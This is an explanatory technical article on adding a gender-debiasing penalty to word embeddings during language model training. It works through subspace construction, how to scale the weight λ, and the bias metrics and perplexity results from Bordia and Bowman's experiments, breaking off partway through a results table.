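# Debiasing penalties on word embeddings in language model training: bias, perplexity and the choice of weight

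## What a debiasing penalty on embeddings is

A debiasing penalty on embeddings is an extra term in the training loss of a language model. The term grows when the vectors for words such as "doctor" or "nurse" point along a direction that encodes gender (or race, or religion), so lowering the total loss also reduces that information in the vectors. The term is multiplied by a penalty weight, λ, which sets how strongly it affects training. Bordia and Bowman (2019) introduced the method for language models in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*. They reported that bias falls as the weight rises, until the model starts to deteriorate. One application they considered was the on-screen keyboard that suggests the next word, where users can see a bias towards "he" after "the doctor said".

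### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In training, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Here the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82, if that word was "all", and −ln 0.08, about 2.53, if it was "that". The average loss over all positions is the cross-entropy. As the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains, gradient descent then adjusts every number in the model, including the word vectors, to lower this average.

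Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy on held-out text, which is text not used in training. Lower perplexity is better. *N-gram Language Models*, another textbook chapter, gives an example with a three-word language, "red", "blue" and "green", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a cross-entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, and a perplexity of exactly 3, the same as choosing at random among three words. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. Its loss is 0.22 on each "red" and 2.30 on "blue", which averages to 0.64, so its perplexity is 1.89.

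Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, so a figure from a newspaper corpus cannot be ranked against one from Wikipedia. Training adds the penalty to the cross-entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so small differences in cross-entropy become larger differences in perplexity. At a perplexity of around 62, which one of Bordia and Bowman's models has, one point of perplexity corresponds to only 0.016 of cross-entropy.

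### Input and output embeddings

A neural network computes with numbers, so it represents each word as a vector, called an embedding. A language model has two embeddings for a word like "nurse", an input embedding that it looks up when it reads the word and an output embedding that it uses to predict the word. To predict the next word, the model processes the context into a single vector, takes the dot product of that vector with each candidate word's output embedding, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

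A designer can also use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying. Press and Wolf (2016) recommended it in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* after finding that it made models smaller and better. Their large model shrank from 66 million to 51 million parameters, and its test perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, fell from 78.4 to 74.3. They also showed that, with separate matrices, each training step changes only the input row of the word just read but changes the output row of every word in the vocabulary. In a shared matrix, the output role should therefore have more influence on the vectors.

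It does, and not only in the recurrent networks of 2016. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model built on the transformer architecture that most current language models share. One version ties its embeddings and the other does not. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

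A debiasing penalty on a tied matrix changes both the input and output embeddings, while untied matrices require a choice of which to penalize. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the smaller models that still tie their embeddings and DeepSeek-V3 among the large ones that do not. The Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion.

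### How "nurse" ends up near "she"

Word embeddings pick up gender associations from the training text. The distributional hypothesis, which dates from 1950s linguistics, holds that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Next-word training favours similar vectors for words with similar continuations, because the network treats similar vectors alike. If the training text often continues "the nurse said that" with "she", the vector for "nurse" has to contain something that raises the score of "she", and the vectors for other words that precede "she" will contain it too. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model trained repeatedly on "the professor said that he", which may come to associate professors with male pronouns only.

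The word vectors place "nurse" nearer to "female" than to "male" because training draws on all the contexts in which a word appears. Counting word pairs alone would suggest that nursing is a male job. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave the expected case unsaid.

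Their paper introduced the geometric treatment of bias that Bordia and Bowman later adopted. They studied public word2vec vectors learned from Google News, with 300 numbers per word. They took ten defining pairs (two words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he"), subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of what the ten differences had in common. When they placed occupations along the line from "she" to "he", "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. These positions correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51).

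They also generated the 150 best analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". A majority of ten crowd workers judged 19% of them to be gender stereotypes, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon". They also noticed a subtler effect, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of these words is about gender. By their measure, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

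### Removing it from finished vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed two ways to remove gender from word embeddings, both of which modify vectors that have already been trained.

The hard version first neutralises each neutral word, meaning one that should carry no information about gender, by removing its component along the gender direction and rescaling the rest to length one. For example, if vectors had only two coordinates, the first being gender, neutralising would change "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). The method then equalises gendered pairs. It moves "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along the gender direction, which leaves "babysit" equally far from both.

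After this treatment, crowd workers judged 6% of the top analogies stereotyped, down from 19%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The vectors lost almost no general quality, and their score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. Equalising does have a drawback for language models. English has the phrase "to grandfather a regulation" but no such use for "grandmother", so a model that predicts text well should treat the two words differently.

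The soft version applies one linear transformation to the whole vocabulary, chosen to balance the change in the similarities between all pairs of words against λ times the squared length of the neutral words' gender components. The vectors stay almost the same when λ is near zero, and a very large λ gives the neutralising step of the hard version. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and found the soft version less effective than the hard version at removing bias, with about the same analogy score, 56.8.

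Neither version suits a language model well. The layers above the embeddings were trained on the original vectors, so editing the vectors afterward gives those layers inputs they never trained on. One can instead start training from debiased vectors, as some work on machine translation had done, but if those vectors remain trainable, further training can restore the gender information.

### Moving the correction into training

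Bordia and Bowman moved soft debiasing into the model's training. They trained the embeddings from scratch, with a loss at every step equal to the cross-entropy plus a projection penalty. The penalty is λ times the squared length of the neutral words' embeddings inside the bias subspace, which consists of the few directions that best capture the differences within defining pairs. They left out equalising.

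The penalty has much the same form as in 2016, but it competes with a different objective. In the soft version for finished vectors, that objective was to preserve the original similarities between them. A model in training has no original similarities to preserve, so the penalty competes with next-word prediction instead. Where the gender component of "nurse" helps to predict "she", the cross-entropy loss strengthens that component, the penalty weakens it, and λ sets the balance. Because λ now weighs the penalty against a different quantity, the earlier value of 0.2 is no guide to a good value here.

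Bordia and Bowman tried the penalty on the input embeddings, the output embeddings and both together. Penalising both raised perplexity by much more than penalising either alone, so they report detailed results for the input embeddings only. They acknowledge that the output embeddings and the rest of the network can still learn the same associations.

Bordia and Bowman used the AWD-LSTM from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017). An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. The AWD variant adds several safeguards against overfitting, chiefly randomly deleting recurrent connections during training and averaging the parameters from late training steps. Bordia and Bowman's network had three layers, 1,150 hidden units and an embedding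 size of 400, and they trained it with a learning rate of 30. The learning rate multiplies the gradient at each step, and 30 is very large. The original setup combined it with gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than 0.25.

Merity and colleagues tied the input and output embeddings in all their experiments. Comparing a penalty on one with a penalty on the other makes sense only if the two matrices are separate, so Bordia and Bowman presumably untied them, but they do not mention this when describing their model. If the matrix was shared, a penalty on "input embeddings only" would have applied to the output embeddings too.

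This is a small model, typical of its time. In its tied form, it has 24 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, 4 million of which are embeddings for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and 33 million on WikiText-2. Llama 3.1 405B, which Jurafsky and Martin use as an example of a large model, has about 17,000 times as many parameters as the Penn Treebank version.

Bordia and Bowman trained it separately on three corpora:

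| Corpus | Text | Batch size | Epochs | Perplexity without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | News articles, scientific abstracts, computer manuals | 40 | 750 | 62.56 |
| WikiText-2 | Curated Wikipedia articles | 80 | 750 | 67.67 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News on sport, health, business, travel and more | 80 | up to 500 | 118.01 |

The Penn Treebank version is heavily processed. It has no capital letters, numbers or punctuation, and its vocabulary is capped at 10,000 words. WikiText-2 is about twice as large, keeps capital letters, numbers and punctuation, and has more than 30,000 distinct words. The CNN/Daily Mail collection holds 219,506 articles, which Bordia and Bowman reduced by a factor of 100 to make the experiments manageable. They chose it for its range of topics. Its ratio of female to male words is the most even of the three, and the Penn Treebank's is the least even.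 They add that an even count does not make the use of pronouns unbiased.

Merity and colleagues had reached test perplexities of 57.3 and 65.8 on the first two corpora with the same architecture. The baselines in the table look a little weak by comparison, and untied embeddings are one possible explanation.

### The claim about a best weight

Bordia and Bowman trained the model on each corpus at several penalty weights between 0 and 1, generated about a million words from each trained model, and measured how unevenly other words appeared near female and male words. They concluded that the penalty reduces gender bias up to an optimal weight, "beyond which the model becomes unstable as the perplexity increases". They drew similar conclusions from all three corpora, and on their slides they call the pattern a trade-off between perplexity and bias.

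The claim raises three questions, and the most basic is what happens as the weight grows. Perplexity might start rising at even a small weight, or it might stay flat over a wide range of weights and then jump. A practitioner would act very differently in the two cases.

Bordia and Bowman claim that past a certain weight, bias increases again, even though the penalty acts more strongly on the component that is supposed to cause it. This is a stronger claim than a trade-off between bias and prediction, which would not by itself produce a best weight. If more weight always reduced bias but worsened prediction, the largest weight would always be best for bias, and the choice would depend on how much prediction quality one was willing to give up.

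The paper uses "unstable" in two ways. In the abstract, the word accompanies rising perplexity. In the results section, it marks the point where the bias measures stop falling, which need not happen at the same weight. Engineers normally use the word for a training run whose loss swings wildly or grows without limit, but every run in the published tables finished with an ordinary, finite perplexity.

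## Building the penalty: word pairs, subspace and loss term

The weights between 0 and 1 that Bordia and Bowman tried mean little until one knows what they multiply. The size of the penalty depends on which word pairs define gender, how many directions go into the subspace, which words count as neutral, and whether the code sums or averages over them. Two people could both set λ to 0.5 and train very different models. The construction has five steps:

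1. Choose defining pairs, such as "he" and "she", whose words both occur in the training text.
2. For each pair, subtract one vector from the other and halve the result. Stack these half-differences as the rows of a matrix C.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of C and keep its first k right singular vectors as the columns of B, with k just large enough to cover 50% of the variation.
4. Collect the vectors of the neutral words as the rows of a matrix N.
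5. Add λ‖NB‖² to the cross-entropy.

### Choosing the defining pairs

Both words of a pair must occur in the training text, because the input vector of a word that never occurs gets no useful training. Bordia and Bowman therefore drew up a separate list for each corpus, with 15 pairs for the Penn Treebank, 46 for WikiText-2 and 28 for CNN/Daily Mail. The WikiText-2 list is the longest partly because that corpus keeps capital letters, so "He" and "he" have different vectors. "Her" appears twice in every list, paired once with "him" and once with "his", which gives its vector extra influence.

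All three lists appear to swap two words by mistake, with "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. The plurals and the capitalised "Husband" and "Wife" are on the correct sides, and Bordia and Bowman's slides show "husband" as male. The swap is harmless for the penalty, as the algebra below shows.

Some pairs capture gender better than others. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their ten pairs on words that crowd workers had listed as male or female by definition, such as "menswear" and "waitress". They checked whether each word lay nearer to the correct member of the pair. This was true of 92% of the words for "she" and "he", but only 75% for "Mary" and "John".

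Good lists are harder to find for other attributes. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias, seven of which had reused lists from earlier work. They scored pairs of opposing lists by ranking the whole vocabulary along the direction the lists define and taking the difference between the lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists of female and male relatives scored 0.909. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white people scored 0.050 and had names in common, including "Harris" and "Robinson". A penalty against racial bias built on those surnames would act on a nearly arbitrary direction.

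Even for gender, two sensible word lists give different directions. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) derives one direction from gendered word pairs and another from people's names, using the same Wikipedia vectors, and finds a dot product of 0.809 between them, which for unit vectors is an angle of 36 degrees. A word vector with no component along one direction could still have up to 59% of its length along the other.

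### From pairs to a subspace

The singular value decomposition writes C as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The first points in the direction along which the half-differences have the largest total squared length, the second in the direction that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. These totals are the squares of the singular values, which lie on the diagonal of Σ. To cover 50% of the variation, one keeps directions in order until their squared singular values add up to half of the sum over all directions. Bordia and Bowman do not give the k that this rule produced.

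Suppose vectors have only two coordinates and two word pairs have half-differences (male minus female) of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The columns of V are the eigenvectors of CᵀC, which has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). Its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first direction carries 90% of the variation, and k is 1. That direction is (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.949, 0.316), midway between the two half-differences. If the vector for "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.5), its component along this direction is (−1.8 + 0.5)/√10 = −0.411, which is on the female side because it is negative. "Nurse" adds the square of this component, 0.169, to the penalty before weighting.

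Removing the component completely would move "nurse" to (−0.21, 0.63), which is neutral with respect to the two pairs on average but not with respect to either one. Its dot product with the first half-difference goes from −0.6 to −0.21. With the second, it goes from −0.18 to +0.21, so by that pair the word now leans slightly male instead of slightly female. These remainders occur because the subspace keeps only part of the variation. Keeping every direction that the pairs span would eliminate them, but in this example those directions fill the whole plane, so the penalty would shrink "nurse" to zero. This is less of a problem in a real model, where 15 pairs span at most 15 of 400 dimensions.

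The order of the words within a pair does not affect the penalty, so putting "wife" on the male side makes no difference. Reversing a pair changes a row of C from r to −r. CᵀC is the sum of rᵀr over all rows, and the two minus signs cancel in each product, so B stays the same. With (−0.8, −0.6) in place of (0.8, 0.6), "nurse" still adds 0.169.

The reversed pair would affect a method that averages the differences. The average of (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6) is (0.1, −0.3), which is at right angles to the direction just found. It would also distort the bias score, which counts how often a word appears near male and female words. In "the doctor and his wife", "doctor" has one male neighbour and one female neighbour, but counting "wife" as male would give it two male neighbours and no female one. Bordia and Bowman's slides use one word table for both purposes, with "husband" and "wife" the right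 way round. In the paper, however, "wife" has a bias score in the WikiText-2 results, even though they say they excluded gendered words from scoring. The list they counted with was probably not the published one.

A more dangerous mistake is to run C through a standard routine for principal component analysis, which first subtracts the average row. In the example the average is (0.9, 0.3), which is the gender direction. Subtracting it leaves (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3), so the leading direction becomes (1, −3)/√10, perpendicular to the correct one. The formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes both words of each pair, measured from their midpoint, so the average is already zero.

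Long half-differences also count for more, since doubling the length of a row quadruples its contribution to CᵀC. A rare pair with noisy vectors can therefore distort B. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues dropped "guy" and "gal" from a standard list because their results improved without the pair, and they suspected the words were too rare. Scaling every half-difference to length one limits the influence of any single pair.

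Pairing the wrong words does more damage than reversing the order of a pair. The difference between "king" and "sister" includes royalty and kinship as well as gender. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's comparison of correctly matched pairs with shuffled ones, training 20 sets of vectors on resampled New York Times articles. With matched pairs, the first direction almost always accounted for a very large share of the variation, and it separated male words from female words. With shuffled pairs, the variation was spread more evenly across directions. Gendered words still stood out along the first direction, but "she" and "his" fell on the same side.

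In a few cases the first direction from shuffled pairs explained more of the variation than the first direction from matched pairs, so explaining a high share of the variation does not prove that a direction is right. Printing and reading the ten words at each end of the direction is a safer check.

### Which words count as neutral

Bordia and Bowman do not list their neutral words, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found it easier to list the words that are gendered by definition and treat the rest as neutral. They searched the dictionary definitions of 26,377 frequent words for terms such as "female" and "brother", then picked out 218 clear cases by hand. A classifier trained on these extended the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of 3 million. It was not very accurate, with an F-score of 0.63 (the measure combines misses and false alarms,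 and 1 is perfect). Some words are ambiguous in any case, such as "nurse", which is neutral as the name of a profession but gendered when it means to breastfeed.

The defining pairs alone would be too short a list of gendered words. The Penn Treebank pairs contain 29 different words, and if all other words were treated as neutral, the penalty would act on any gendered word whose partner is missing from the corpus. The published WikiText-2 list also leaves out "brother" and "sister", which the other two lists include.

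Names are harder to classify. Bordia and Bowman measure bias in names such as "Katherine", "Peter" and "Henry", which implies that an ideal model would associate these names with neither gender. Penalizing "Katherine" makes it harder for the model to predict "she" as the next pronoun, and it is not obvious who benefits from that.

The penalty could instead apply only to a short list of words where stereotypes do the most harm, such as the 327 occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues used in one of their measurements. This should raise perplexity less, but it leaves indirect associations in place, because words outside the list, such as "softball", can keep their gender component.

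### The loss term and the scale of λ

The complete training loss is

cross-entropy + λ‖NB‖²

N has one row per neutral word and B has one column per direction, so NB contains the component of each neutral word along each direction. The squared Frobenius norm, ‖NB‖², is the sum of the squares of these components. It grows with the number of neutral words, while the cross-entropy in Merity and colleagues' recipe is an average over positions in the text.

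Before training, the unweighted penalty is roughly 11 times the cross-entropy. This estimate treats all 10,000 words of the Penn Treebank vocabulary as neutral, which is a slight overcount, and assumes that k is 3. Merity and colleagues start each embedding coordinate at a random value between −0.1 and 0.1. The average square of such a value is 0.2²/12, or 1/300, and so is the average square of an embedding's component along any fixed unit direction. Each word therefore contributes an average of 3/300, or 0.01, and the unweighted penalty starts near 100. An untrained model gives all 10,000 words about the same probability, so its cross-entropy is about ln 10,000, or 9.2.

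At λ = 1, the penalty starts out about eleven times as large as the cross-entropy. At 0.1 the two are about equal, and at 0.001 the penalty is about 1% of the cross-entropy. WikiText-2 has a vocabulary of more than 30,000 words, so the same λ produces a penalty at least three times as large there, but Bordia and Bowman used the same series of weights for both corpora. The charts on their poster extend to λ = 100, where the weighted penalty would start near 10,000.

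However, training updates depend on the gradient of the loss, not its size. For a neutral word, the penalty's gradient is 2λ times the word's projection onto the subspace. For "nurse" in the example, it is 2λ × (−0.39, −0.13), so each step moves the vector the opposite way, towards (−0.21, 0.63), by an amount that depends on the learning rate and gradient clipping.

The penalty acts on every neutral word at every step, but the cross-entropy changes an input embedding only when the word occurs in the current batch. In the recipe of Merity and colleagues, a Penn Treebank batch has 40 sequences of usually about 70 words. That gives about 2,800 positions for a vocabulary of 10,000, and common words fill many of these. Nothing therefore opposes the penalty for most input embeddings at most steps. A small λ should be enough to remove the gender component of a rare word, while a common word such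 as "said" would need a much larger one.

The model can also reduce the penalty without becoming any less biased. If all input embeddings shrink to a tenth of their length while the weights that the first layer applies to them grow tenfold, the network computes exactly the same function, but ‖NB‖² falls to a hundredth of its value. Other versions of the penalty avoid some of these problems:

| Penalty before weighting | Value at the start | Depends on vocabulary size | Falls if all embeddings shrink |
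|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over words, ‖NB‖² | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Average per word, ‖NB‖² divided by the number of neutral words | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Average squared cosine, with each word's squared component divided by its squared length | 0.0075 | No | No |

With 10,000 neutral words, a weight of 1 on the sum of their penalties is the same as a weight of 10,000 on the average. A published value of the weight λ is therefore useful only with the exact formula.

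The squared cosine lies between 0 and 1, so it is the easiest version to interpret. It is close to the "direct bias" measure of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which is the average absolute cosine between neutral words and the gender direction. They found a direct bias of 0.08 for occupations and took this as confirmation that many of these words have a substantial gender component. However, random vectors with 300 coordinates would average about 0.046, more than half as much.

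Cosines also depend on the number of coordinates. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that direct bias fell exponentially as the number of coordinates grew in vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text. For random vectors, the average squared cosine is k divided by the number of coordinates, here 3/400. It is sensible to divide the penalty by this figure so that it starts at 1 in a model of any size. Trained vectors need not follow the same rule, though, so λ may still need adjusting when the model size changes.

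### Input embeddings, output embeddings or both

The input and output embedding matrices affect different predictions. In "the nurse said that she", the input embedding of "nurse" influences the prediction of the pronoun, and a penalty on that embedding weakens the influence. The keyboard that suggests "he" after "the doctor said" is another example. In "she works as a nurse", "she" is already in the context, and the model uses the output embedding of "nurse" to score it as the next word. If that embedding has no component in the bias subspace, the context vector's component in that subspace adds nothing to the score. A penalty on the input embedding of "nurse" does not affect this prediction.

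This may explain why Bordia and Bowman found that penalising both matrices raised perplexity so much. Each penalty removes information that the other leaves available. Their poster lists the comparison between the two matrices as a conclusion but gives no figures, so it is unknown how much perplexity rises when only the output embeddings are penalised.

If the input and output embeddings are separate matrices, each needs its own B, because the coordinates of one have no fixed relation to those of the other. In a tied model, such as the original AWD-LSTM of Merity and colleagues, a weight that worked for separate input embeddings may be too high, because the penalty affects both kinds of prediction. But Press and Wolf's analysis implies that the cross-entropy loss updates every word's vector in a tied matrix at every step, so the penalty has less influence on rare words.

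### When to estimate the subspace

Bordia and Bowman update C and N at every iteration, so B changes with the embeddings. Decomposing a matrix of 15 rows and 400 columns takes very little compute. Bordia and Bowman do not specify whether the gradient also passes through B. If it does, training can lower the penalty by moving "he" and "she" until the direction between them turns away from "nurse", without moving "nurse" itself. Treating B as a constant within each step prevents this.

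Early in training, B has little to do with gender. The half-differences of random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so no direction stands out. The 50% rule would therefore keep six or seven directions for the 15 Penn Treebank pairs. The penalty would then start near 200, not 100, and fall as the number of directions fell, even if no word became more neutral. Fixing k in advance avoids these jumps.

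van der Wal and colleagues measured how long a gender direction takes to form. They trained an LSTM with tied embeddings on about 90 million words of Wikipedia for 40 epochs, using three random seeds and no penalty, and saved the model at many points along the way. At each point they trained a linear classifier to tell male from female words by their embeddings, using 82 pairs such as "son" and "daughter". Its accuracy on words held out from its training was about 85% after one epoch and settled at about 93% after three.

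Most of this information ended up in a single coordinate of the embeddings, which they call the gender unit. A classifier that used only this coordinate started at chance and reached about 90% after four epochs. They divide the process into three phases:

- **Formation**, the first 30% or so of the first epoch. Different coordinates take turns as the best indicator of gender, and none of them is the final one.
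- **Consolidation**, up to about the third epoch. The final gender unit is in place, and the other embeddings gradually reorganise around it.
- **Specialisation**, the rest of training, in which the gender signal grows stronger.

A subspace fixed during formation would therefore point in the wrong direction for the rest of training. Formation took about 27 million words in this model. The Penn Treebank's training text has just under a million, so formation would take about 30 of Bordia and Bowman's 750 epochs if the model learned as much from repeated text as from new text, though it probably learns less.

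One could leave the penalty off until B stops turning, which is easy to check by comparing B between epochs. But stereotypes also form early. The average gender component of 54 occupation words grew fastest in the first half of the first epoch. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, also acquired its female association sooner than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. By the time the penalty starts, the later layers may have learned to rely on these associations. Van der Wal and colleagues did not train with a penalty, so an early penalty might also change where gender information ends up.

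Van der Wal and colleagues' other main finding is that the gender unit mainly separates female words from all other words, while the information that identifies male words is spread over the remaining coordinates. They connect this to earlier evidence that language models treat masculine as the default and predict a feminine word only after explicit evidence for it. A penalty with k = 1 may therefore act mostly on female associations and miss many male ones. When van der Wal and colleagues removed one direction from the finished embeddings, the embeddings' average male bias rose.

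The asymmetry also raises a doubt about the formula. The penalty pulls the components of neutral words towards zero, which is neutral only if male and female words lie at equal distances on either side of it. Suppose "she" is at 0.9 on the gender direction and "he" is at 0.1. The midpoint is then 0.5, so a neutral word at zero is much closer to "he". If the network uses a high value as evidence for "she", it would treat that word as masculine by default. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar offset in their vectors, where "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of zero, with "female" further out. Their equalising step, which Bordia and Bowman left out, centres each pair on zero. A simple correction is to subtract the average midpoint of the defining pairs from every neutral word's vector before projecting it onto B, so that the penalty pulls "nurse" towards the point halfway between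 "he" and "she".

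## What happens to bias and perplexity as the weight grows

The penalty changes word vectors, but users of a language model see only the text it generates, so Bordia and Bowman measured bias there. They based their claim about a best weight on counts of words near male and female words, and these counts are noisier than they appear in the published tables.

### Scoring a single word

The bias score compares a word's share of all positions near female words with its share of all positions near male words. Suppose a text has 2,000 positions near female words and 8,000 near male words, and three words have these counts:

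| Word | Near female words | Near male words | Female share | Male share | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 12 | 16 | 0.60% | 0.20% | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| doctor | 5 | 40 | 0.25% | 0.50% | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| table | 3 | 12 | 0.15% | 0.15% | ln 1 = 0 |

A positive score means the word leans female. "Nurse" appears more often near male words than female words, but the text has four times as many positions near male words, so it still scores 1.10. Because of this adjustment, a model that writes "he" ten times as often as "she" could score zero on every word. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019), which re-tested the penalty, therefore also reports the ratio of male to female words.

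The score is still in use. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists it among the metrics for generated text, and *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) includes a version with a weighted window in its evaluation of large language models.

*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) shows how to put an error bar on a score of the same form. The standard error is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the word's counts near female and near male words. For "doctor" in the example, this is √(1/5 + 1/40), or 0.47, so the 95% interval runs from −1.62 to 0.24. The interval includes zero, so even 45 gendered neighbours are too few to rule out that the word is neutral.

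### From word scores to μ, σ and β

Bordia and Bowman use two numbers to summarise the scores of all words in a text except gendered words and stop words such as "the". The first, μ, is the mean of the absolute scores, which in the example is (1.10 + 0.69 + 0)/3, or 0.60. The second, σ, is the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.74 in the example.

A third number, β, is the slope of the straight line that best predicts a word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. Suppose the three words score 0.50, −0.30 and 0.10 in the generated text. Then μ is 0.30 and β is 0.44. If the model instead reversed the sign of every score, so that "nurse" had −1.10 and "doctor" 0.69, μ would stay at 0.60 but β would be −1. Bordia and Bowman therefore recommend β over μ and σ, which do not capture changes in individual words. They removed outliers before fitting the line but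 do not give the rule they used.

Chance affects the measures in opposite directions. It raises μ, because a random error in either direction moves a neutral word's score away from zero. Valentini and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 0.71 for a neutral word with four neighbours of each gender, so chance alone would give such words an average absolute score of about 0.56. The μ values in the sweeps below lie between 0.34 and 0.84 with the fixed window, so chance may account for much of them. A model that writes fewer female words would also get a higher μ, because smaller counts are noisier.

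Random error in the training scores lowers β. If half the variance in those scores were random error, a model that reproduced every real association perfectly would have a β of about 0.5. Bordia and Bowman point out that β never exceeds 1, and a β above 1 would mean that the model amplifies the bias in its training text. But if the training scores are noisy, a model could amplify that bias and still have a β below 1.

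The printed formula also adjusts for the size of the two groups twice, which matters to anyone reimplementing the score. Dividing a word's count near female words by the total for all words near female words already adjusts for group size, but the formula then divides again by how common female words are. Applied literally, it would give "table" a score of ln 4, or 1.39. The published figures suggest that the code adjusted only once. When scores form a bell curve centered on zero, μ is about 0.80 times σ. The training texts are close to this, with μ = 0.83 and σ = 1.00 for the Penn Treebank and μ = 0.80 and σ = 1.00 for WikiText-2. A double adjustment would shift the curve away from zero and make μ larger relative to σ.

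### Two definitions of "near"

The fixed window covers the ten words before a word and the ten after it, and gives each of these 20 words a weight of 5%. Bordia and Bowman tried several sizes between 5 and 15 words. A narrow window captures more about the word itself, while a wide one captures more about the topic of the passage.

Bordia and Bowman's slides use a passage about a doctor from the news corpus. "Doctor" occurs four times in it, and the four fixed windows contain seven male words ("he" four times, and "his", "uncle" and "son" once each) but no female words. On this passage alone, the score would be the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The score is often undefined for rare words even in a long text.

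The "infinite" window counts words at any distance. An adjacent word has a weight of 5%, and each further step multiplies the weight by 0.95, so about 60% of the total weight lies more than ten words away. In the passage about the doctor, this window also counts "wife", 15 words before the first "doctor", with a weight of 2.4%.

The infinite window avoids most zeros but can produce extreme scores. Suppose a rare word occurs once, five words from "he" and 100 words from the nearest female word, with no other gendered words nearby. The ratio of the weights is 0.95⁹⁵, or 0.0077, so the score before adjustment is −4.87. For such words, the score depends mostly on the distance to the nearest female or male word. This may be why μ for the Penn Treebank's training text is 3.81 with the infinite window and only 0.83 with the fixed one. A score of 3.81 corresponds to a 45-fold difference. But for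 the CNN/Daily Mail training text, the infinite window gives a μ of only 0.77, and Bordia and Bowman do not explain why the corpora differ so much.

### The three sweeps

Bordia and Bowman generated text from each model by giving it 2,000 random starting points and drawing up to 500 words from each, or about a million words per model. They chose each word at random according to the model's probabilities. They call the starting points "random seeds", but these are not repeated training runs. The samples they print from the CNN/Daily Mail models are hard to follow at every weight, including zero.

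These tables give the results for the models with a penalty on the input embeddings. The first row of each gives the scores of the training text itself.

Penn Treebank:

| λ | Perplexity | μ, fixed | μ, infinite | σ, fixed | σ, infinite | β, fixed | β, infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | | 0.83 | 3.81 | 1.00 | 4.65 | | |
| 0 | 62.56 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 0.91 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
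| 0.001 | 62.69 | 0.69 | 2.43 | 0.88 | 2.98 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 62.83 | 0.63 | 2.56 | 0.81 | 3.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 62.48 | 0.64 | 2.30 | 0.82 | 3.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 62.50 | 0.70 | 2.91 | 0.91 | 3.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 63.36 | 0.76 | 3.43 | 0.96 | 4.06 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 62.63 | 0.84 | 2.42 | 0.94 | 3.02 | 0.38 | −0.30 |

WikiText-2:

| λ | Perplexity | μ, fixed | μ, infinite | σ, fixed | σ, infinite | β, fixed | β, infinite |
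|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | | 0.80 | 3.70 | 1.00 | 4.60 | | |
| 0 | 67.67 | 0.70 | 3.48 | 0.84 | 4.29 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 67.84 | 0.69 | 2.32 | 0.84 | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 67.78 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 2.69 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
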